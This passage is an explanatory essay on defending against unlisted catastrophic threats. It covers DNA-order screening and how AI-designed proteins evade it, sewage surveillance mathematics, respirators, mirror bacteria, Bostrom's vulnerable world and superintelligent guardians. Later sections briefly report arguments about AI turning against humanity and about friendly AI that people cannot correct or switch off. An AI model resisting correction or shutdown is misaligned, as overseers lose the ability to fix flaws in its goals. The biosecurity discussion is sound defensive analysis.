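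The record is even shorter for newer technologies. After one year without a disaster, the same calculation rules out only yearly risks above 95 percent.

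## Engineered pathogens: lists, monitoring and physical barriers

Genetic engineering is new, so humanity's long survival gives almost no information about the viruses and bacteria that people might design. Nobody can list them all. Cooke points out in *Preparing for the unknown* that biologists have not yet described most of the many millions of virus species that already exist. Engineers could create more, and an adversary could study the defenses before choosing one.

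The defender would like to show that

∀x: if x is a pathogen that somebody could make and release, x will not cause a catastrophe.

Defenders can't go through all pathogens one at a time, but they can check for those on a list, watch for anything that is spreading, or block the routes by which any pathogen enters the body. Watching and blocking are forms of threat-agnostic defense, which relies on what threats have in common, so defenders don't need to know which one is present.

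### Checking DNA orders against a list

Biologists can order custom DNA by sending a company the sequence they want. Screening software compares each order with known "sequences of concern", such as genes for toxins, and flags close matches. *Beyond sequence similarity* describes this as a rule-out test, meant to confirm with high confidence that an order is safe. In practice, the software can rule out only known sequences of concern and their close variants.

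The software also raises false alarms. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a study in which an average of 34 percent of a popular comparison program's results wrongly indicated a match to a pathogen or toxin.

AI has made it easier for dangerous sequences to get past screening against a list of known threats. Design programs can propose a new sequence for a protein that should fold into much the same shape as the original, and so might still do the same job. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) redesigned proteins of concern in this way and ran the results through screening software, which missed thousands of variants. The researchers then worked with other organizations to update the software, which afterward flagged 97 percent of the redesigned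 proteins.

An adversary would look for the 3 percent that screening misses, but each attempt risks discovery. If misses are independent, someone who places two orders for dangerous sequences has a 99.9 percent chance of having at least one flagged. As a separate safeguard, companies also check who their customers are.

Some of the designs that the software missed may not work. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites a laboratory study of harmless proteins, which suggested that the design programs tested may not be good enough to make a protein that still works but differs enough to escape the updated software. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues also gave four updated screening programs a harder test. Two passed without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better.

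They still expect this kind of screening to get worse as design programs improve. If AI becomes able to design working proteins that hardly resemble natural ones, comparing sequences will no longer catch them. Software that predicts what a sequence does could replace the comparison, but none is ready for use.

*The Four Pillars*, a proposal for defending against engineered pathogens, is more optimistic. It argues that checking a result is generally easier than producing it, so AI should help those who screen for dangerous designs more than those who create them. This is true of NP problems when the checker receives a certificate. But people who order a dangerous sequence don't supply a certificate of what it does. The screener has to work that out from the sequence, and no software is ready to do this.

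Outsiders also have trouble judging how good the screening is. Wittmann and colleagues release their detailed data only on request, because it could help an attacker.

### Searching sewage for anything that grows

*A Global Nucleic Acid Observatory for Biodefense and Planetary Health* (2021) proposed monitoring "the relative frequency of everything biological" in rivers and sewage. The method, metagenomic sequencing, reads fragments of all the DNA or RNA in a sample, whereas an ordinary laboratory test looks for one pathogen, such as influenza. Grimm writes in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics* that metagenomic sequencing was too expensive for routine use until recently.

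The search has four steps:

1. Technicians collect sewage, usually once a week, and a machine reads about a billion short fragments of its genetic material.
2. Software counts how often each sequence appears and compares the counts with those from earlier weeks.
3. It flags any sequence whose share keeps multiplying by about the same factor.
4. Experts work out what the flagged sequence comes from and whether it is dangerous.

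The software looks for sequences that are becoming more common, rather than ones that are merely new, because sewage contains so many rare organisms that a search may keep turning up sequences nobody has seen before. A new epidemic grows roughly exponentially at first, since hardly anyone is immune and each infected person infects about the same number of others. Cases of ordinary winter colds can grow this way too, so experts have to review the results.

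A defender who relies on this method no longer needs a complete list, but it must still be true that every pathogen that could cause a catastrophe would spread widely and leave genetic material where somebody is sampling.

### How many infections come before the alarm

The number depends on how much genetic material an infected person sheds. SecureBio, the nonprofit that runs what used to be the Nucleic Acid Observatory, measures this by the share of sequencing reads (fragments read by the machine) that come from a pathogen when 1 percent of people have it. *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* describes how SecureBio combines sewage data with public health records to estimate this share. For the Covid-19 virus, the estimate was about one read in 8 million in a week when 1 percent of people caught it.

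Suppose a new virus sheds as much as that, and each weekly sample yields a billion reads. If 1 percent of a city caught the virus in a week, that week's sample would contain about 125 reads from it. If the software needs 10 reads in one sample to confirm the growth, it would get them when 0.08 percent of the city caught the virus in a week. If infections double weekly, the three earlier samples would have contained about 1, then 2 or 3, then 5 reads.

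Adding everyone who caught the virus in earlier weeks brings the total to 0.16 percent. If the laboratory then takes seven days to process the sample, the total doubles to 0.32 percent, or 3,200 people in a city of a million, before anyone is alerted.

In general, let N be the number of reads in a sample, k the number needed for an alarm, and r the share of reads that come from the virus when 1 percent of people catch it in a week. If infections double every d days and processing takes L days, the share of people infected by the time of the alarm is

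0.01 · k/(N·r) · 2^(L/d) / (1 − 2^(−7/d)).

The table shows results for different doubling times and amounts of sequencing, with the other assumptions unchanged. The times until half the city has caught the virus are based on infections doubling at a constant rate. In reality, growth would slow as people became immune, so there would be somewhat longer to act.

| Doubling time | Reads per sample | Infected by the alarm | Time from alarm until half the city has caught it |
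|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1 billion | 0.50% | 20 days |
| 3 days | 10 billion | 0.05% | 30 days |
| 7 days | 1 billion | 0.32% | 51 days |
| 7 days | 10 billion | 0.03% | 74 days |
| 14 days | 1 billion | 0.39% | 98 days |
| 14 days | 10 billion | 0.04% | 145 days |

Ten times as much sequencing always detects a virus 3.3 doublings earlier, but that is only ten days for the fastest virus, whose infections double every three days. Faster processing matters more in that case. Cutting the processing time from seven days to three would lower the share of people infected by the time of detection from 0.5 to 0.2 percent. The timing of samples matters too, because if the virus reaches the detectable level the day after one sample, it will have infected four times as many people by the next sample six days later.

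SecureBio simulated a different detector, which looks for signs of genetic engineering, and got a similar result. With one large sequencing run a week, costing about $1.5 million a year, a virus that sheds like Covid-19 would typically infect 0.2 percent of people in the monitored areas before an alert. If an outbreak began somewhere without monitoring, many more people could catch the virus before it reached a sampled sewer.

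### The programs running in 2026

SecureBio and its partners run CASPER, a network that by October 2025 was processing sewage from twenty US cities, at about a billion read pairs per sample, according to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*. By March 2026 it had published 1.3 trillion reads and detected measles 21 times (SecureBio, 2026). One detection was traced to a single case in an area of more than a million people. SecureBio cautions that it cannot judge the system's sensitivity without knowing how many cases the system missed, a problem astronomers also have with asteroids.

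The group's fastest measles warning reached health officials seven days after sampling. The group hopes to cut this to five days and eventually to three. It has collected more than 16,000 nasal swabs in Boston. AI models now do about 80 percent of the work of reviewing flagged reads.

CASPER is less general than the 2021 proposal. SecureBio says it uses CASPER to raise alerts about known pathogens and to find signs of genetic engineering, but does not list growth detection among the current uses. So this part of the running system still relies on knowing something about the threat.

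The UK Health Security Agency's PRISM program can test one sewage sample for many pathogens. The agency's *Sewage detectives* (2026) announced £3 million for PRISM's next phase.

### Why a leaky barrier can end an outbreak

Detection protects people only if somebody can then stop the spread. Epidemiologists write R₀ for the average number of people each infected person infects when nobody is immune or takes precautions. If barriers stop a fraction e of those infections, the average becomes

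R = R₀(1 − e).

An outbreak dies out if each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. If each would infect R₀ others without barriers, the barriers have to stop more than 1 − 1/R₀ of infections. That threshold is two-thirds if R₀ is 3 and 90 percent if R₀ is 10.

Suppose R₀ is 3 and barriers stop 80 percent of infections, so R is 0.6. A thousand infected people then infect 600 others, who infect 360, who infect 216, and so on. The outbreak ends after about 1,500 further infections, even though the barriers fail to stop one infection in five. Without barriers, the same thousand people would infect 3,000, who would infect 9,000, who would infect 27,000.

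With masks, the defender only needs to show that infected people will infect fewer than one other person on average, not that every infection will fail. This is a much easier goal than Mozilla's. An attacker who finds one of Firefox's last ten flaws can use it against any number of people, but a virus that gets past one mask infects one person and then has to get past the next mask.

Barriers can also slow an outbreak without bringing R below 1. Suppose a virus has an R₀ of 3 and infections double every three days. Barriers that stop half of infections would lower R to 1.5, and infections would then double about every eight days. In the earlier example, the time between the alarm and half the city catching the virus would rise from 20 days to 54.

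R is an average, however. An outbreak can continue in a workplace or neighborhood that has no barriers, even while it dies out elsewhere.

### Masks, filters and ultraviolet light

Barriers can work against unknown pathogens because, as *How I think about catastrophic biological risk* argues, pathogens dangerous to humans vary almost endlessly but must all enter a human body. The paper estimates, as a personal judgment, that attacks aimed at people account for more than 95 percent of biological risk, with most of the rest coming from attacks on agriculture. Masks would not protect crops from those attacks.

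*The Four Pillars* describes the airways as the hardest route to protect, because people cannot stop breathing for long, while water, food and surfaces are easier to sterilize. It compares five kinds of breathing protection. A protection factor of 100 means the wearer inhales one particle for every hundred in the air.

| Equipment | Protection factor | Price per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Surgical mask | Below 10 | $0.05–$0.10 |
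| Disposable N95 mask | About 10–100 | $0.50–$1 |
| Reusable rubber (elastomeric) respirator | About 100–1,000 or more | $20–$80 |
| Respirator with a powered fan | About 10,000 | $600–$2,500 |
| Sealed suit with its own air supply | About 1 million | $2,000–$10,000 |

The proposal favors the reusable respirator, which can last six months in use without new filters and more than ten years in storage. If it also filters exhaled air, two wearers have a combined protection factor of 100 × 100, or 10,000. The proposal suggests that this might stop any pathogen from passing between people through the air, because a person can breathe out only so many particles. Like the physicists' argument about colliders, this is a bounding argument whose weak point is in its premises. It assumes that people wear the masks properly and at the right times.

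People often take their masks off together, to eat or sleep. Suppose everyone wears a respirator 90 percent of the time. If they took them off at independent times, two people would both be unprotected for only 1 percent of their time together, but if they all take them off at the same meals, the figure is 10 percent. With an R₀ of 10, infections at those meals alone could keep R at about 1. Shared meals are a common-cause failure because they remove everyone's protection at once, as a stolen administrator's password can in a layered network.

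Cleaning the air protects people when they are not wearing masks. Suppose fresh air replaces the air in a room twice an hour, and a filter removes as many particles as eight more replacements would. Going from two replacements an hour to the equivalent of ten cuts the concentration of particles to a fifth. If the risk of infection is proportional to the number of particles inhaled, this prevents 80 percent of infections through the room's air. The filter gives less protection to two people talking face to face, because particles can pass between them before reaching it.

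Far-ultraviolet light can have the same effect by inactivating microbes in the air. It has a shorter wavelength than ordinary germicidal light and penetrates skin much less. *The Four Pillars* notes that installing it would not require much alteration to buildings. It also suggests filling rooms with triethylene glycol, a vapor that seems to kill microbes and to be safe to breathe, but calls for more studies of both claims.

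### Two plans that combine them

In his 2022 paper *Delay, Detect, Defend*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt predicted that within a decade tens of thousands of people would be able to get the information needed to start a pandemic single-handedly. He proposed delaying the development and misuse of dangerous pathogens while governments build systems that reliably detect new ones and prevent nearly all infections. Screening DNA orders helps with the delay, and it only has to work until the other defenses are ready.

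Andrew Snyder-Beattie and a team at the funder Open Philanthropy developed the four pillars plan, which consists of protective equipment, clean indoor spaces, early detection, and medical treatments designed after scientists identify the threat. The team thinks the plan could reduce the risk of the worst biological catastrophes by at least half, according to the careers organization 80,000 Hours.

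*The Four Pillars* estimates that the equipment, clean spaces and detection might be achievable by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. Between 12 and 45 million Americans would have to keep working outside their homes to maintain power, water, hospitals and other essential services. Forty million respirators at $50 each would cost $2 billion. The proposal's target of 30 million respirators for less than $500 million requires a price below $17 each. Some manufacturers claim to make them for less than $5.

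Respirators could matter even to people who never meet an infected person. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Geneva Centre for Security Policy, 2023) describes a "Wildfire" pandemic, in which essential services break down because a lethal, highly contagious disease makes workers afraid to go out. To keep working, they need equipment they trust.

### Delay, silence and refusal

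A warning helps only if somebody acts on it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) asks who would decide whether an unfamiliar sequence is a laboratory contaminant or the start of a pandemic, how much evidence should trigger a response, and who would have the authority to order one. If infections double every three days, two weeks spent deciding would multiply them by about 25, from 0.5 to about 13 percent of the city in the earlier example.

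Vaccines would probably come too late to stop a fast pandemic. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Esvelt pointed out that the omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States within 100 days of its first sequencing. Even the most ambitious vaccine programs aim to have a vaccine ready in 100 days, and a pathogen released in several places at once would spread faster than omicron did. Respirators stored near the people who need them could be in use within a day. The plan for clean indoor spaces allows two weeks to adapt a building, which is a long time when a pathogen is spreading that fast.

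If several pathogens were released together, vaccine developers would have to split their effort among them, but a respirator filters all the airborne ones at once. Physical barriers would have to be good enough to stop the most contagious airborne pathogen, and would then stop the others too.

A pathogen that causes no symptoms for years is harder to deal with. HIV spread for decades before doctors discovered it in the 1980s, because severe symptoms usually take eight to ten years to appear. Metagenomic sequencing doesn't depend on anyone feeling ill, so it could give a much earlier warning. According to *Comparing sampling strategies for early detection*, a study from the Nucleic Acid Observatory, it probably wouldn't find a silent pathogen early enough to eradicate it, but detection after one person in a thousand, or even one in a hundred, has been infected would still bring major benefits.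 At that point, at least 99 percent of people could still avoid infection.

People would have to believe the warning, though. *The Four Pillars* assumes that they will wear respirators if infection means certain death. During a silent pandemic, they would see hardly anyone ill and would have to rely on what experts told them about a genetic sequence found in sewage.

Not everyone has to cooperate. Suppose a share c of the population always wears respirators that block nearly everything in both directions, and the rest never do. If people mix at random, an infection can pass only when both people are without one, so

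R = R₀(1 − c)².

An outbreak with an R₀ of 3 dies out if more than 42 percent of people wear respirators, and one with an R₀ of 10 dies out if more than 68 percent do. These figures are optimistic, because people who refuse masks may spend much of their time with one another, and the outbreak could continue among them.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed components and their DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Nobody has made one, and existing life could not evolve into one because all those molecules would have to reverse at once. Past survival of natural pathogens therefore puts no limit on how dangerous mirror bacteria could be.

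In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) worked out the danger of mirror bacteria from what biologists already know. Immune systems recognize many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, and mirror molecules have the wrong shapes. In experiments, mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibody production. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin or gut, and a healthy immune system usually clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply until they killed their host. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror bacteria, so mirror bacteria might also spread through soil and water. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

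This danger was not obvious to experts. According to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, the biologist George Church said in 2010 that mirror pathogens could not infect us, but he later co-wrote the warning with 37 others. Most of the 38 began as skeptics, and some had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. *The Four Pillars* notes that most lists of biological threats would probably have left out mirror bacteria.

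The argument remains uncertain because nobody can test it on a real mirror bacterium without creating the danger. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) notes that some parts of the immune system depend less on molecular handedness and might still respond. Immune cells that swallow bacteria might also kill mirror ones, but nobody knows.

Much of the case for barriers would not hold for mirror bacteria. The formula for R describes infections that pass from person to person, so it does not apply to bacteria growing in soil or dust. Masks on infected people would not block bacteria from these sources, so respirators would provide a protection factor of 100 instead of 10,000. *The Four Pillars* says 100 might not be enough for people working outdoors, who would also need clean places to eat and sleep. Finland and Switzerland have shelters designed to keep out biological weapons,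 but these could hold only about 0.2 percent of the world's population. Adamala and colleagues expect that mirror antibiotics and resistant crops could protect only some people and places, because nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems.

They therefore recommend that nobody create mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. In 2024 they thought the ability to make them was at least ten years away and would require large investments, which leaves governments time to act. They also suggest monitoring purchases of some of the necessary ingredients. This again relies on a list, but the list is short and covers an early stage of a project nobody has completed.

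Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* warns that scientists' self-restraint will not be enough. The article adds that if the technology became feasible, it is hard to imagine how anyone could stop a sufficiently determined person from using it.

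## Bostrom's urn: threats not yet invented

Biologists worked out the danger of mirror bacteria before anyone had made one, but people may not recognize the danger of other inventions in time. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and gray ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have drawn many balls without finding a black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

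Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb turned out to take several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Szilard could hardly have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. No government could have collected all the glass, metal and batteries. Sooner or later, extortionists, fanatics and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

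### What makes a world vulnerable

Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing even the worst crimes, and the world has no reliable way to make governments cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them.

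By devastation, Bostrom means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. He describes four types of vulnerability:

| Type | How devastation happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Well-meaning people set off a hidden danger by accident | A physics experiment converts the Earth into strange matter |
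| 1 | Destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong incentives to use a devastating weapon | The side that strikes first in a nuclear war survives almost unharmed |
| 2b | Many people gain from slightly harmful acts that add up | Carbon dioxide warms the climate several times as much as it really does |

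A weapon can be Type-1 even if no one person could destroy civilization with it. If anyone could destroy a city, hundreds of people acting separately might together do enough damage. A more powerful weapon can count even if it is harder to make. Suppose a team of five people with some training needs a year to make a weapon. Most cities will probably survive if the weapon is a single nuclear bomb, but if it is a pathogen that could kill billions after one release, civilization probably won't last more than a few years.

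Bostrom considers it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

### A list that nobody can write

The claim that there is a black ball is existential:

∃t: people could invent t, and t would by default devastate civilization.

The claim that there is none is universal:

∀t: if people could invent t, then t would not by default devastate civilization.

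Deciding whether a neural network is robust near a given picture is coNP-complete, but the question is precise, and a computer can list every altered picture and quickly test each one. Nobody can list every possible technology or quickly test whether one of them would devastate civilization. The most convincing proof that a technology is a black ball would be the catastrophe itself. Scientists can sometimes calculate the answer instead. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations showed that it would not.

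It is also hard to estimate how complete a list of uninvented threats is. Astronomers can compare two telescopes' lists because both telescopes can detect the same asteroids, but nobody can yet search for threats that depend on undiscovered physics. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, used a rougher method. He listed 100 threats from space and counted how many of them scientists had discovered in each decade. The rate seems to have passed its peak, which might suggest that few remain. But Stone assumes that a list of threats to a galaxy-wide civilization would be less than half complete, because new physics could reveal new classes of them. This caution seems right, since a falling rate of discovery can also mean that people have exhausted their present methods.

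The record of past inventions is no more reassuring. If people had drawn n balls at random and none was black, the rule of three would put the chance that the next one is black below 3/n. But if that chance were 3/n, the next n draws would have about a 95 percent chance of including a black ball. Nor are the draws random, because some inventions become possible only after others, and later ones can be much more powerful.

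Bostrom suggests imagining that the balls have different textures, which hint at their color before anyone draws them. A cheaper way to enrich uranium, for example, already seems dangerous. He also imagines that strings tie some balls together, so that drawing one pulls out others. He therefore recommends slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development.

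### A million people who could do it

Suppose N people each have the means to devastate civilization, and each has an independent chance p of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If a million people each independently have a one-in-a-million chance of destroying civilization in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does so that year is about 63 percent, even though almost all of them are harmless.

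*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses this formula to estimate how long civilizations last. The chance of surviving y years is (1 − p)^(Ny), which falls to one half after about 0.7/(Np) years.

| People with the means | Each person's chance per year | Chance of devastation per year | Years until the chance of survival falls to half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in a million | 63% | 0.7 |
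| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 69 |
| 3,000 | 1 in a million | 0.3% | 231 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.003% | 23,000 |

Limiting access lowers N, the number of people able to use a dangerous technology. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for everyone else, so that nobody needs a private DNA synthesis machine. Sotos estimated how many people might be able to use a dangerous new genetic technique by counting the scientists who had published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. He found about 180,000. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of survival would fall to 50% in less than four years.

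Secrecy can also lower N, but the risk of a leak follows the same formula. If 1,000 scientists know a secret and each has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that it stays secret that year is about 1 in 23,000.

Deterrence lowers the chance that someone will attack, but only if that person fears punishment. Suppose one person in a population of a million is certain to attack and nobody else ever would. The average chance of attacking is one in a million, but the chance of devastation is 100 percent, and deterring everyone else makes no difference.

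Detection lowers p by stopping attacks before they succeed. If a million people make one serious attempt a year between them, and the police stop 99 percent of attempts, the risk falls to 1 percent a year. The risk over a century is still 63 percent. To keep that risk below 1 percent, the police would have to stop 99.99 percent of attempts.

The formula assumes that attacks succeed or fail independently, which may be too pessimistic. Suppose each person has a two-in-a-million chance of trying, but there is an even chance that the weapon doesn't work for anyone. Each person's chance of success is still one in a million, but the risk in the first year falls from 63 to 43 percent.

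Small reductions in the number of attackers may achieve little. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5 to 10 percent. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everyone, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could be anywhere from one to thousands. Halving the number of attackers helps only if the number falls from above that threshold to below it. If the threshold is equally likely to fall in each of the four ranges 1–10, 10–100, 100–1,000 and 1,000–10,000, the chance of this is about 7.5 percent.

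For nuclear war, N is already small. Sotos estimates that about two people, the leaders of the United States and Russia, could end civilization with nuclear weapons. But if each had a 1 percent chance of doing so in a year, the risk over a century would be 87 percent. In a Type-2a world, the main task is therefore to lower p by changing what the leaders stand to gain.

### Has technology favored attackers before?

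Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, argues that past technological revolutions give little reason to expect such a collapse. Computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers have not taken over the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen about a millionfold without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of the world's population killed in war each year varied widely between 1400 and 2013 but showed almost no long-term trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and aircraft.

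Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that attackers are usually defenders too. An invading country has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to protect their own computers. An invention that makes attack easier therefore both helps and threatens everyone.

In the reply *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, Cullen (2024) points out that war deaths do not measure the balance between offense and defense. A strong defense can make a war longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. An attacker also needs an advantage only long enough to win, and a conquered people gains nothing if the balance later returns to normal. Cullen is mainly concerned with AI systems that turn against humanity, which might not need to defend themselves against their own weapons. A poisoned atmosphere, for example, would kill people but not machines.

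Cullen adds that the worst wars have become deadlier. Before 1600, no conflict in the data killed more than 100 of every 100,000 people worldwide, but several did in each century afterward. A reader of Cullen's reply suggests instead that the global death rates rose because wars now involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War, for example, killed about 4.5 percent of the British population but barely affected the global rate.

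Tabarrok's explanation does not cover the people in the many-actors formula. Wei Dai points out in a comment on Tabarrok's essay that somebody who wants to destroy the world with a disease has nothing to defend. In another comment, Gwern notes that engineers could build nuclear weapons far larger than any that exist, but no sane government has a use for them. Their absence shows that the few governments able to build them didn't want to, but if a million people could, some might. Tabarrok's data are therefore better evidence about wars between states than about lone attackers.

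Even between states, the balance can differ from one conflict to another. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* illustrates this with three imaginary countries. One builds impenetrable walls to keep out a neighbor that wants to invade. Its other neighbor has biological weapons but has never used them for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls remove that fear. Similarly, a government that had equipped its own population with respirators could become more willing to release a pathogen elsewhere.

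### Preventive policing and world government

Bostrom argues that a general ability to survive black balls would require two large changes. States would need to be able to stop almost anyone who began preparing an act of mass destruction, which he calls preventive policing. The world would also need global governance strong enough to stop governments from committing such acts themselves and to make every state police its own people. If a pathogen could kill billions after one release, a single state that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everyone.

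To show how far preventive policing might go, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". AI analyzes the recordings as they arrive and alerts an officer if it detects something suspicious. The officer can then question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 percent of world economic output.

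The system would need an extremely low rate of false alarms. Suppose there is one plotter a year among 8 billion people, and the system wrongly flags one innocent person in 100,000. That makes 80,000 innocent suspects for each plotter. Bostrom expects that after the destruction of a few cities, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. To stay within that limit, the system could wrongly jail no more than one innocent person in 80 million each year. A false alarm does less harm if it leads only to a question from an officer, so many more would be acceptable at that stage.

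Tyranny is a more serious objection, because a despot could use the same system to prevent any rebellion. Bostrom also warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. If people with a harmful ideology captured it, no other country would be left to show a better way. In effect, he proposes protecting civilization from many dangerous people by giving enormous power to a few, who might also be dangerous.

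Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a black ball this century, and the system would prevent nine catastrophes in ten. It would lower the risk of devastation by 9 percentage points. If it also had a 9 percent chance of producing a permanent tyranny, and tyranny would be equally bad, it would not be worth building. Nobody has good estimates of these numbers.

Bostrom doubts that governments could wait for a black ball before building the system, because building it would take years and a dangerous discovery might spread online within days. They could build it in advance and leave it mostly switched off, but he acknowledges that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would carry its own risk. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use would reduce that risk.

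Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a sufficiently dangerous technology appears, as a comment in the discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* points out. Critics sometimes misread him as saying that the world must adopt it. He does not judge overall whether governments should build such a system, and he suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and better tracking of dangerous materials.

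### A superintelligent guardian

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every field. An aligned one would reliably try to do what people want, and it could have several advantages as a defender.

A defender could look for dangerous inventions before anyone else reached them. *An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* argues that attackers and defenders need much the same abilities, since both have to understand a system and search for its weaknesses. A defender with a long lead should therefore find most weapons first, and it might recognize many of them by calculation, without building anything. The essay adds that general countermeasures, such as formally verified software, can reduce how much a defender has to search.

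Controlling materials could give the defender more time. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, argues that even a superintelligent attacker would need physical things that take time to make, such as billions of doses of a virus. Sotos concludes that people could still resist such an attacker, but a superintelligent defender could make better use of the delay. The defender could also watch for preparations, and an attacker who needs many steps has to hide all of them. Delay and monitoring would help much less against a weapon that anyone could make in an afternoon from glass, metal and a battery.

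A guardian could also limit what everyone else owns. In *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, Jordan Stone (2026) considers capping each group's resources below the smallest amount that could cause a catastrophe, and giving an enforcer far more than anyone else. The enforcer would not need a list of threats, because the cap would cover even unknown ones, as long as they required a lot of energy or matter. But the enforcer would also have to stop groups from pooling their resources, and Stone worries that policing this would threaten people's freedom.

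Sotos rejects the idea of a superintelligent protector as "the pinnacle of hubris". A more practical objection is that the protector may arrive too late. A superintelligence has to be good at everything, including biology, so Sotos expects software that is extremely good at biology alone to come first. Malicious people could use that software before any protector existed.

Several guardians might also compete with one another. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that an attacking AI can ignore laws that a defending AI has to obey, and that an attacker who wins in one field, such as biology or computer security, may be able to break the defenses in all the others. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected heavy spending to favor the defender once it covered every route of attack, but a new invention can open a route that nobody has covered.

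In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) expects friendly AI systems to fail as defenders in many scenarios, partly because people would not trust them with enough power. Byrnes thinks the remaining options are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AI with general human abilities, or relying on friendly AI that people cannot correct or switch off. If people could correct the friendly AI, they might stop it by mistake or because an attacker tricked them. But if nobody could correct it, a flaw in its goals would be permanent.

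Defense can also fall behind when AI speeds up both sides but some delays stay fixed, as one comment on Tabarrok's essay argues. Suppose an attack takes 100 days to prepare, and the defender needs 20 days to develop a response and 10 more for people to approve it. The defense is ready with 70 days to spare. If AI makes both sides ten times faster but approval still takes 10 days, the attack is ready after 10 days and the defense after 12. A guardian could act without approval, but people would then have to trust it even more.

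### Catastrophes with no defense

For some threats, even an immediate response would be useless. Nobody could outrun the bubble from vacuum decay, so a guardian would have to stop anyone from ever creating one.

*Destroying the universe* gives about a 25 percent chance that an advanced civilization could deliberately trigger vacuum decay, but rates this as very unlikely with the resources of the Earth or even the solar system. Cosmic rays provide little evidence about the most advanced methods, because their collisions involve two particles at a time, while an attempt to trigger decay might bring a huge number together in an exact arrangement.

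Capping resources such as energy would not exclude every method. One possible bubble would need less than a kilojoule, about enough to lift 100 kilograms by a meter. The difficulty would be arranging the particles, which seems practically impossible, so the guardian would have to watch for equipment that could do it. Another method, making tiny black holes, seems to require engineering on the scale of a galaxy, which would be much easier to notice.

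Watching becomes harder if people settle other stars. A guardian a thousand light-years away would see preparations a thousand years late, so every settlement would need its own guardian. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Stone quotes, notes that 100 billion settled star systems would face 100 billion centuries' worth of this risk every century. Keeping the total risk below 1 percent per century would require each system's risk to be below about 1 in 10 trillion.

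In the 2025 essay, Stone lists what a system of government would need to prevent this. Among other things, it would have to know every route to such a catastrophe, observe anyone who followed one, and have the power to stop them. Stone says these conditions "basically describe God" and suggests delaying travel to other stars until people have found a solution. The first condition would again require a complete list of possible threats.

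By 2026 Stone had become more optimistic about defense in ordinary warfare between stars. Clouds of debris around a star system, for example, might destroy anything that approached at close to the speed of light, though they couldn't stop vacuum decay. Advanced civilizations might also come to agree on moral questions, which would lower p everywhere at once, but with 100 billion systems the agreement would have to be almost perfect.

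Distance could still save some people. As a reply to *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* points out, the universe is expanding, so eventually nothing will be able to travel between distant groups of galaxies. After that, a guardian in one group could not watch settlements in another, but a catastrophe in one group could never reach another.
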